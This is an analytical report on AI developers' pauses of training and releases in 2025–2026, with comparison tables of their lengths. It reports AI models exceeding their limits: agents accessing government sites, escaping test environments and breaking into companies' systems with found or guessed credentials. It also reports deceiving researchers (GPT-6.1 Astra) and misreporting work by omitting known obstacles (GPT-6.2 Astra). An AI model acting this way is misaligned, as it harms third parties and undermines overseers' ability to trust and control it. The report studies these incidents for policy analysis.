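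In its incident report, OpenAI gave the failure of 20 September as the reason for the pause, and both of its conditions for resuming refer to that failure or to the system in which it occurred. Press accounts differed on the cause. The Siasat Daily connected the pause to OpenAI's disclosure, at about the same time, that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. Those incidents may have made OpenAI more cautious.

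OpenAI resumed RL training and internal inference on 1 October, after fixing further weaknesses that its red-teaming had found and that could have let agents escape. According to an ANI news agency story in The Tribune, OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days. That figure counts from the incident to the resumption and is correct for the first run that OpenAI stopped. The other training runs stopped later, by 25 September at the latest, so they were paused for between 6 and 11 days. OpenAI did not say in its statement when it resumed evaluation or any pretraining that it had stopped.

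The public learned none of this until 23 October, when OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*. By then, OpenAI had been training its most capable models again for 22 days. Anyone relying on its public statements would have believed on 22 October that the pause was in its fifth week. In August, OpenAI had announced the two-week pause only after ending it. This time it announced the pause while it was under way but reported the end late.

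Some news reports made the episode look longer still. An early Reuters story, carried in KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, dated the incident to 2 September, which is 29 days before 1 October, not the 11 that OpenAI gave. That date is almost certainly an error, because OpenAI's own report gives 20 September, which matches the 11-day figure. Later Reuters copy, such as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), gives only the month.

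### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, three days after OpenAI announced the training pause, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI confirmed the report the same day, but does not appear to have published when it made the decision. The model would have updated GPT-6 Astra, which had gone on sale earlier that month, and people expected the update to be much better at handling tasks without human help.

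OpenAI cancelled the model because of its behaviour in internal tests. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarised the Journal's report that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and had taken actions beyond the scope of its tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that it had not met safety standards. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, put it more mildly, saying that the version "didn't quite meet the bar". She said it had become more persistent in completing tasks, a strength that OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour.

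OpenAI had met the same problem in the long-horizon model, whose persistence made it useful for research but also led it to get around restrictions. The company restored access to that model after adding safeguards. With GPT-6.1 Astra, it cancelled the planned release and announced no condition under which the model could return. It also does not seem to have published the standard the model missed or by how much it missed it. Outsiders therefore know that OpenAI was prepared to cancel a launch over a model's behaviour, but they cannot tell how bad the behaviour has to be.

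This is OpenAI's clearest case of a test result alone keeping a model from customers. It involved no break-in at another company, and the reported reason was not a newly dangerous ability. But the decision came during a training pause and a day before technology executives were due at the White House, so other considerations might have affected its timing.

The cancellation did not interrupt OpenAI's other releases. According to Gangwar, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before, at about the time of the training pause. These models had evidently finished training, so the pause in the research clusters did not prevent their release. GPT-6 Astra remained OpenAI's flagship, and there is no sign in the reports that the company withdrew it.

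The fate of the underlying pretrained model is less clear. The version number suggests that GPT-6.1 Astra was GPT-6 Astra with further post-training, though OpenAI doesn't appear to have confirmed this. If so, OpenAI could discard the update and train again from the same starting point. GPT-6.1 Astra might also have come from the large RL run that OpenAI restarted on 28 August, since that run was for future versions of Astra. In that case, the model failed OpenAI's tests even though the company had delayed the run to put stronger requirements in place. This is conjecture, and the one-month interval between the restart and the cancellation fits other explanations too.

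OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* launched a successor and a second model on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation became public. According to a Bloomberg story in Mint, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at reporting its work to users.

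OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but it was still unreleased when GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it, so its pause has no final length. Customers waiting for a better Astra got GPT-6.2 Astra between 17 and 47 days later than planned, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 Astra was due.

The successor did not clearly solve both problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI released them anyway, presumably because it judged this fault less serious than the ones in GPT-6.1 Astra. It has not published scores for the shelved model, so nobody outside the company can compare the two.

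## Anthropic's pauses in 2026

Anthropic chose to hold back models or training three times in 2026. It kept Claude Mythos from the public in the first half of the year, stopped some tests and training in the summer after its models broke into other organisations' systems, and in the autumn delayed training its next model and suspended general releases. A government order also led it to withdraw Claude Fable 5 for about 18 days in June. As with OpenAI, nearly all the dates come from the company itself. It disclosed some of the most important dates late, in a reply to a critic and in a share prospectus.

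### Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April. The model was much better than earlier ones at finding and exploiting flaws in software. *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing* (Romero, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at this work, and that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. If Anthropic had sold the model to anyone who wanted it, attackers could have used it before software makers repaired the flaws.

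Anthropic therefore kept Mythos from general customers and gave it to roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* The partners were to find and fix flaws in important software under a programme called Project Glasswing. But an unauthorised group got access on the day of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches, a software developer's blog that is critical of Anthropic.

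Anthropic did not say in April how long it had already been holding the model. Amodei gave the dates in October, in an X post replying to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy specialist who had accused the company of caring mainly about winning the race to superintelligence. The fullest account is a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026). It says Anthropic had trained a Mythos-class model by February, gave it to a very small number of partners while it finished its safeguards against hacking, and released it to the public in June. Amodei wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

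Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, likewise reported that Anthropic held the model back for four months. According to a Russian report, *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), Amodei said that Anthropic had originally planned to release it in February, which would make the whole four months a delay. If Anthropic had only finished training by February, ordinary testing and launch preparations would have taken up some of that time. If they took a month or two, the delay would be two or three months.

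The Chinese version seems more likely, because it is more detailed and fits the other evidence better. Anthropic's staff had an early version of the model by 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. In late March, drafts of the announcement leaked, and The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reported that they described training as finished and outlined a slow rollout. That same week, however, the company told Fortune that it was still "training and testing" the model. The main training may therefore have ended in February, with more work to follow.

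The four months also include both a period of no release and a longer period of limited release. Anthropic confirmed in late March that selected customers were already testing the model. Even if training ended on 1 February, the first outsiders waited at most eight weeks for access. The limited release then lasted at least nine weeks, until June.

Anthropic may have had another reason to wait. In the leaked drafts, it called Mythos "very expensive for us to serve" and said it wanted to make the model much more efficient before any general release. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) argued that a shortage of computing power had probably influenced the decision. Three days before the announcement, Anthropic had stopped subscribers from using Claude through outside agent software such as OpenClaw, and its website had had reliability problems. If Anthropic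 could not have served Mythos to the public in the spring anyway, the safety decision delayed the release by less than four months.

None of this shows that the stated danger was false. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, believed Anthropic because the company had published demonstrations and large security firms had agreed to take part, so a bluff would soon have failed. His argument is good evidence of what the model could do, but it doesn't establish how much the computing shortage mattered. When Amodei later listed the Mythos delay among the decisions that had cost Anthropic money, Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agreed that they were costly. He also thought that other legitimate considerations had forced several of them.

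In April, Anthropic had no plan for a general release, so it had published no release condition for outsiders to track. Amodei later said the company released the model once its safeguards were ready, but he doesn't appear to have said what test they had to pass. The model released to the public in June was probably Claude Fable 5, which shares a system card (a published account of a model's tests and risks) with Claude Mythos 5. If so, Anthropic never lifted its hold on the original Mythos Preview and released a related model instead.

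### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 soon after launching it, and the model was unavailable for about 18 days. It was evidently one of the two models in Perez's account of the June export-control order, and Mythos 5 was presumably the other.

The government's order forced this withdrawal, so it was not a developer's pause. Anthropic may still have chosen its scope. Export controls normally restrict what foreigners can obtain, but Anthropic removed the models for everyone, perhaps because it had no quick way to tell foreign users from others. But nothing suggests that the company would have withdrawn Fable 5 without the order.

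### The summer halt

On 23 July, Anthropic stopped its external cybersecurity evaluations, which test how well its models can hack. It also paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. These are simulated settings in which a model practises tasks during training. Anthropic's models had broken into real organisations during tests. On 20 July, OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely attackers of Hugging Face. That news might have led Anthropic to go through its old test records, though this is a guess from the dates.

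Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports that Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems, and that Anthropic disclosed another case in early September. Anthropic's IPO prospectus gave more detail in October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that an outside testing partner had left internet access on despite instructions to turn it off. The sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. In one, an early version of a model working on an unsolvable task found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to somebody else's system. It then collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed a person's private data.

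The four models in the prospectus probably correspond to the three breaches disclosed in July and the one in September. If so, only the details were new, although Hindustan Times says Anthropic had not previously disclosed these incidents.

Turning off the internet access would be enough if the testing partner's mistake was the whole cause of the incidents, but Anthropic would have to change how it trained its models if they were also too willing to break into systems they shouldn't access. Anthropic first told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals, though Mowshowitz notes that it later walked back this letter. It paused RL environments as well as tests, which suggests that it was worried about more than one partner's settings.

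Anthropic continued its other work. It described the halt in a post on 31 August and released a new model, Fable 5.1, the next day. The exact length of the RL pause does not seem to be public. If it began no earlier than 23 July and had ended by 31 August, it lasted at most 39 days. It is also unclear when the external evaluations fully resumed and what standard Anthropic set for resuming them.

### The late start to pretraining

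In his essay of 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. The main aims were to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, because Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had at the time. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model works, and anyone who stole them could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards.

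Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had caused the delay, which makes it precautionary. The summer's breaches probably still affected the standard that Anthropic wanted to meet. But they don't explain the security half of the decision well, because preventing theft is a different problem from containing an AI agent.

Anthropic postponed a run that had not begun and continued smaller-scale research, so strictly speaking nothing stopped. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the following weeks on their post-training anyway. Another replied that somebody would blow the whistle if Anthropic were using the announcement to hide that it was racing ahead. That is a reasonable answer to the suspicion that the delay is invented, but a weaker one to the suspicion that it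 is real and made little difference to Anthropic's work, because an employee would then have no lie to expose.

A delay of exactly six weeks that ends in January must have begun on or after 20 November, at most ten days before Amodei announced it. If Anthropic had planned to start at the beginning of November, the delay would be at least two months, which is also consistent with "at least six weeks".

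Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". He does not seem to have said what progress would satisfy Anthropic, who decides, or how much computing power the run would have used. The company did describe its work in the meantime, including security repairs and staff transfers.

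Johnson also mistakenly presented the six weeks as a delay to the model's public release. This is misleading because Anthropic had not started to train the model, and its release was presumably still many months away.

### The disclosure in the prospectus

Anthropic had already disclosed a delay to investors in the prospectus (S-1) for its stock-market listing, filed on 26 October. According to Tech Trenches, which quotes the prospectus, Anthropic had "recently" chosen to delay the pretraining of a new frontier base model "for more than a month" to better protect model weights from theft.

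This was probably the delay that Amodei described five weeks later. Both statements concern the start of pretraining for a new frontier model, and both give the security of its weights as a reason, although Amodei added alignment. If so, the prospectus described a planned delay, because the original November start was still in the future. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic had "paused training" for more than a month, as if the pause had already happened.

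The alternative is that Anthropic had already postponed the run by more than a month when it filed the prospectus, and then postponed it again. The total delay would then be longer than the essay's figure. This is possible only if November was a revised date, and nothing in Amodei's account suggests that it was.

Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, but accepts that the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk makes the disclosure stronger evidence than a blog post. It confirms the delay and roughly how long Anthropic expected it to last, but not the exact dates.

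In its prospectus, Anthropic described safety delays as a business risk. It warned that its models might improve more slowly than those of rivals without similar precautions, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. More than 80 percent of the previous quarter's revenue had come from models less than six months old, so a long gap between models would hurt sales. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic would take on embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. The delay disclosed in the prospectus is a modest exception.

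### The hold on new releases

In the November essay, Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models", which delayed some launches. The company had tested its misuse classifiers, the software that screens requests and answers for signs of abuse, and found that they were not good enough for more capable models. The pause is to last until the classifiers improve.

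Amodei did not date the start of the hold, but the company's release record limits the possibilities. Between September and November, Anthropic released at least these models:

| Model | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | by 29 September |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November |

If the hold covers every new model, it began after 9 November and was at most three weeks old when Amodei announced it. It could be older if Anthropic does not count updates such as Fable 5.2 as new frontier models. Scripps News mentioned both the hold and the updates to Mythos and Fable, but did not explain how they were related. If updates don't count, Anthropic could keep improving the models it sells throughout the hold, which matters to customers.

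Anthropic does not seem to have named the models it is holding back or published the standard that the classifiers must meet. The hold applies to general release, so the company could still give a model to selected partners, as it did with Mythos.

Amodei mentioned another pause, in which Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and limited its use while staff continued testing it and strengthened their monitoring and controls. He wrote in the past tense, so the restriction may have ended before the essay appeared. The passage Johnson quotes includes neither the model's name nor any dates, and the model could be one of those Anthropic is keeping from customers.

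### Waiting periods of 14 days and of 60 to 90 days

Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called this a small first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better successors without human guidance.

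The rule would have had little effect a few years ago, when models did hardly any AI research. Claude now writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merges, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). By Anthropic's measure, it also "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development. A better model can therefore speed up work on the next one almost as soon as it is ready. Amodei compares a waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it keeps this cycle from accelerating out of control while people study the new model.

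The rule exempts security, alignment and safety work. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic can use the new model for such work as soon as the company has cleared it for internal use. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety, and that the essay doesn't provide for anyone to check the 14 days or publish a log of what the model did. The boundary is hard to draw, because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful for building its successor. Anthropic could meet much of Tech Trenches's objection by having one of its several embedded evaluators inspect such cases.

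Anthropic counts the 14 days from the end of training, but staff often use a model before then. If an unfinished version is allowed to help with research before the count begins, the rule will delay less than it appears to. "The frontier" could also mean either the best model Anthropic has or the best model anyone has. Under the second meaning, a developer in second place might never have to wait.

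Amodei wants Congress to require a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days for new frontier models with significantly greater capabilities. A qualified government agency could extend it. He defends Anthropic's shorter trial by arguing that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports. He adds that Anthropic may lengthen the trial over time.

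Competition probably explains the difference. If only Anthropic waited 90 days, its rivals could use their newest models in research during that time, whereas a law would make every American frontier developer wait. Anthropic also has a strong interest in the cycle it proposes to slow. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, using AI to improve AI is the company's core business plan, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

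| Measure | What it restricts | Length | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late start to pretraining | Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress, in January at the earliest |
| Release hold | General release of new frontier models | Open | Better misuse classifiers |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of a new frontier model in capabilities research | 14 days | The passage of time |
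| Waiting period proposed for the law | The same use, at every frontier developer | 60 to 90 days | The passage of time, unless an agency extends it |

### What Amodei wants in law

The waiting period is one of five principles Amodei proposes for federal legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and limits on the pace of frontier development. Mathur reports that developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and regulators could block training and internal use as well as commercial release. These powers would go further than the EU's, which do not expressly include the power to pause training.

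Amodei considered two ways to apply the last principle. The government could limit the computing power developers use for AI research, or it could forbid them to train or deploy models beyond set capability thresholds until their safeguards had improved to match. He was more "enthusiastic" about the thresholds because they give companies a reason to make their technology safer. The length of a pause would then depend on how quickly the developer improved its safeguards, as it does under the companies' own policies, but a public body would judge the improvements. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence for this role.

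Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks this relies too heavily on the regulator. Freedom Bunker quotes his complaint that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also argues that the rules would favour established companies that can afford large legal teams. The cost would be a greater burden for a small company trying to reach the frontier, although the rules would not apply to developers far behind it. His point about officials is harder to answer, because the export-control order of June had already shown that a government can remove a model from the market for its own reasons.

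*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Amodei rejects a halt to AI development but promises that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

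Anthropic had promoted a weaker law weeks earlier. According to Tech Trenches, Politico reported on 16 October that the company was circulating a draft bill in Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to show a federal judge an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state rules, though an Anthropic policy official soon said the company would revise that part. The essay names no bill or sponsor for the speed limit, so it is unclear which version Anthropic will push for. The October draft would not have let officials impose a delay like the one Anthropic chose for its next model, because nobody had claimed that the model posed an imminent danger.

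## Other cases, worrying results that led to no pause, and the lengths compared

OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the known pauses of 2026, but Meta also reports one, and the practice goes back to at least 2019. Before 2026, models were weaker and companies worked to longer schedules, but the earlier cases are useful for comparison because a few of their dates are better documented than those of the recent cases.

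### Cases before 2026

The first well-known release hold was OpenAI's, over GPT-2, a language model it announced on 14 February 2019. OpenAI said in its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), that it was withholding the full model because people could use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released a much smaller version immediately, a medium one in May and one about half the size of the full model in August. It released the full model on 5 November, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019), so the hold lasted 264 days.

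OpenAI held the model back as a precaution, with no incident to respond to and no policy with thresholds yet in place, and called the decision an experiment. In February it promised only to discuss the matter again in six months. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI moved to a "staged release" in May, but *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own later account, presents the stages as its choice from the start. The difference affects how to count the delay, because a final release that follows a planned series of stages isn't late.

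The evidence OpenAI gathered during the hold was mixed. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University had found that 72 percent of one group of readers judged the model's articles credible, against 83 percent for real articles from the New York Times. OpenAI said such results made it more cautious. In November, it justified the full release partly by reporting that readers found the full model's text only marginally more credible than the August version's (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10) and that OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its software for detecting GPT-2's text was right about 95 percent of the time, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

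By then other developers had released larger models. OpenAI acknowledged this and said it had kept to its plan so that the field would have a test case of a complete staged release. The last weeks of the hold may therefore have served more to demonstrate a procedure than to keep a dangerous tool from anyone. When the hold began, some researchers had called the decision a publicity stunt, while others thought it was a smart precaution.

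A leak may also end a hold before the developer intends. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service before publishing the weights, which leaked after 12 days.

GPT-4 is a doubtful case of a pause. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), its training ended in August 2022. OpenAI released it 195 to 225 days later, on 14 March 2023, a date that *One Small Step for Generative AI, One Giant Leap for AGI* (2023) confirms. OpenAI says it spent more than six months of that time making the model safer. Forecasters it consulted expected that the release would speed up the race between developers less if OpenAI waited another six months, but OpenAI did not wait. Nobody seems to have shown that OpenAI had planned an earlier launch, so the wait may have been its normal schedule.

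Two years later, the normal schedule was apparently much shorter. On 11 April 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI now gave testers days instead of months. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One current tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, called the change "reckless".

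OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. A former employee also objected that OpenAI tested unfinished versions of its models, and the company answered that these were nearly identical to the final ones. Automation could well explain some of the time saved, but it doesn't help much with slower work, such as having outside experts probe a model for weeks.

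Shorter test periods also make pauses more visible. In the months before GPT-4's launch, OpenAI could find a fault, repair it and test again without missing a deadline. A company that allows one week for testing has to postpone the launch to do the same repair. Some of the increase in announced pauses since then may reflect tighter schedules more than greater caution. The extra tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, which took almost a week, might not have counted as a delay in 2022.

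### OpenAI's open-weight model

OpenAI's open-weight model of 2025 is a rare case in which outsiders know the planned date. The company first aimed for June. Altman then moved the launch to later in the summer because his researchers had done something "unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*, so the first postponement was not about safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reported on 12 July that OpenAI had postponed the model again, for the extra safety tests, the week before the planned launch, and that Altman had set no new date. OpenAI released the model, named gpt-oss, on 5 August, according to Goldman's *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (2025).

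If OpenAI had planned to launch on a working day of the planned week, the second postponement delayed the launch by 18 to 22 days. Counting from the June target instead would give 36 to 65 days, but it would mean attributing to the safety tests a delay that began for another reason.

No bad result is known to have caused this pause. OpenAI's Aidan Clark said the standard was high because the company could not withdraw the model once people had downloaded it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, as a well-funded attacker might. Even then, it did worse overall than o3, an OpenAI model below the High threshold in both areas. The results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

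Outside reviewers made 22 recommendations about these tests. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as most urgent, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company doesn't seem to have said which ones it acted on during the extra three weeks and which earlier.

### Meta and Google in 2026

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote on X on 15 September 2026 that Meta had postponed Muse by several months to work on safety and security, as ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported. He gave neither the original launch date nor the date the delay ended. He mentioned no test result or incident, so the delay looks precautionary.

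It is unclear what Meta delayed. ETV Bharat describes Muse as an advanced AI model, but Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) describes it as the company's personal AI agent, which would make it a product built on a model. If Infobae is right, the delay was a weaker measure than most release holds, because a company can postpone a product while it continues to use and improve the underlying model.

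Zuckerberg mentioned the delay days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He presented it as proof that a company could take its time without asking rivals to do the same. A longer delay would strengthen his example, which is a reason to find the actual dates before comparing "several months" with the other cases.

Google is not known to have paused a model after its Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May 2026. The break-ins happened during a hacking test run by Irregular, an Israeli company that tests models for developers. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, a Bloomberg story, reports that the test involved a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. Gemini guessed a password and got into the real company's service. In the other two cases, it used login details it found in public collections of code.

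A fault in Irregular's test environment had given the model internet access. Irregular told the affected developers in late July. Google confirmed the breaches in September, when the Wall Street Journal reported them. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google had not thought the breaches warranted public disclosure because the companies had suffered no harm. Google also did not regard them as misalignment, because Gemini stopped each time once it identified the service as real. Google worked with Irregular to change the tests. None of the September reports mentions any pause by Google.

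The breaches behind Anthropic's summer halt had happened in Irregular's tests too. If Irregular's warning arrived by 23 July, it may have prompted that halt. The two companies' problems differed somewhat. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Claude did not stop when it recognised that it was inside real companies. Gemini did stop, but only after it had guessed a password and got in, so Google's defence is only partly reassuring. Anthropic paused work for weeks after much the same failure in the same contractor's tests, while Google, as far as outsiders know, did not pause any.

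### Results that delayed nothing

Some worrying results caused no delay because the safeguards were ready, as with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical knowledge make chemical or biological weapons, but it had already been preparing stricter safeguards.

Wallace and colleagues note that OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on the web, as High in biology at its launch in July 2025. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. No delay is known in any of these cases, but outsiders can't tell whether the developers finished the safeguards early or quietly set the launch dates to allow time for them.

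OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in the same month that it held back gpt-oss, although it had rated the agent as the more dangerous of the two in biology. OpenAI could monitor how people used the agent, block dangerous requests and withdraw it if necessary. It could do none of this with gpt-oss once anyone could download the weights. The comparison suggests that a developer's decision to pause depends at least as much on its safeguards as on how bad the test results are.

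### Why announced pauses give no rate

These cases also show why nobody can use a list of announced pauses to work out how often a bad result leads to one. That calculation requires counting all bad results and those that led to a pause, but the list leaves out unannounced pauses and bad results that led to no pause.

Suppose developers get 100 worrying results in a year and pause after 20 of them. They disclose 16 of the results that led to a pause, but only 8 of the 80 that did not. An outsider who sees these 24 results would conclude that developers pause about 67 percent of the time, when the true rate is 20 percent. If developers instead disclose 6 of the 20 results that led to a pause and 64 of the other 80, the apparent rate is about 9 percent.

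Real disclosures are incomplete in both ways. Google said nothing publicly about the Gemini breaches for months and, as far as is known, paused nothing. Anthropic reported its fourth hacking incident only after a researcher had resigned over safety. As for pauses, the public learned of the extra week for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Bloomberg, and OpenAI disclosed its pause of the long-horizon model after restoring access. Results like those for Opus 4 become public because developers usually publish a system card when they launch a model. They have no such occasion to report a bad result for a model they never release.

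Developers also decide what counts as a bad result. Google did not count break-ins at three companies as misalignment, while OpenAI counted a limited breach of its network restrictions in September. Two firms with the same test results could therefore report different numbers of failures.

The recorded lengths are probably distorted as well. Short pauses are likely to be missing from the list, because a developer can finish a three-day pause before any outsider notices. Leaving out pauses that are still under way, because they have no final length, can have the opposite effect by removing some of the longest.

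### The lengths compared

The table lists each measure separately. It omits GPT-4, whose wait may have been ordinary, and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic withdrew under a government order.

| Developer and case | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Source of the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2 (2019) | Precaution | Release of the full model | 264 days | OpenAI; Synced |
| Anthropic, first Claude (2022) | Precaution | Release | Roughly six months | Amodei |
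| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Extra tests; cause unclear | Release | Almost a week | Bloomberg |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss (2025) | Precaution | Release | 18 to 22 days past the plan | Altman, through The Decoder; Goldman |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos | Hacking ability | General release | About four months, partly with limited access | Amodei |
| Meta, Muse | Precaution | Release | "Several months" | Zuckerberg, through ETV Bharat |
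| OpenAI, long-horizon model | Behaviour in internal use | Internal use | Unknown | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, after the Hugging Face break-in | Incident | Research runs with code or internet tools | Unknown; many still stopped on 18 August | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, models meant for deployment | Incident | RL training | Two weeks | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, largest planned RL run | Incident and test results | RL training | At least 10 days | OpenAI |
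| OpenAI, Astra inside the company | Test results | Work below the new security standard | Unknown; began 7 August | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Astra | Test results | Release | 27 days from announcement to first customers | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, September pause | Incident | Training, evaluation and tool use | 11 days for the first run, 6 to 11 for other training | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Behaviour in tests | Release | None; shelved | Wall Street Journal; OpenAI |
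| Anthropic, summer halt | Incidents | External hacking tests | Unknown; began 23 July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, summer halt | Incidents | Higher-risk RL training | Several weeks, at most 39 days | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, next model | Precaution | Start of pretraining | At least six weeks planned | Amodei; prospectus |
| Anthropic, new frontier models | Weak misuse classifiers | General release | Still open on 30 November | Amodei |
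| Anthropic, unnamed model | Unclear | Full internal deployment | Unknown | Amodei |

Only eight of the 19 rows have a figure for the length of a finished pause, and four of those figures are approximate or round, without published start and end dates. Four other rows have only a limit, a plan or a vague phrase. The remaining seven have no length because the developer left out at least one date (five rows), the model never came out (one row) or the hold was still open (one row).

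The finished pauses lasted from almost a week (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 264 days (GPT-2). Those in 2026 lasted from 11 days to about four months. An average would mean little because some pauses are measured from a planned launch, others from an announcement and others from an incident.

Release holds tended to last longer than training pauses. The four training pauses known to have ended lasted 11 days, two weeks, at most 39 days and, for OpenAI's largest run, probably no more than 39 days. The holds on GPT-2, the first Claude and Mythos each lasted about four months or more, and the hold on Muse may have too. But the holds on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gpt-oss and Astra all lasted less than four weeks, so the two kinds overlap in length.

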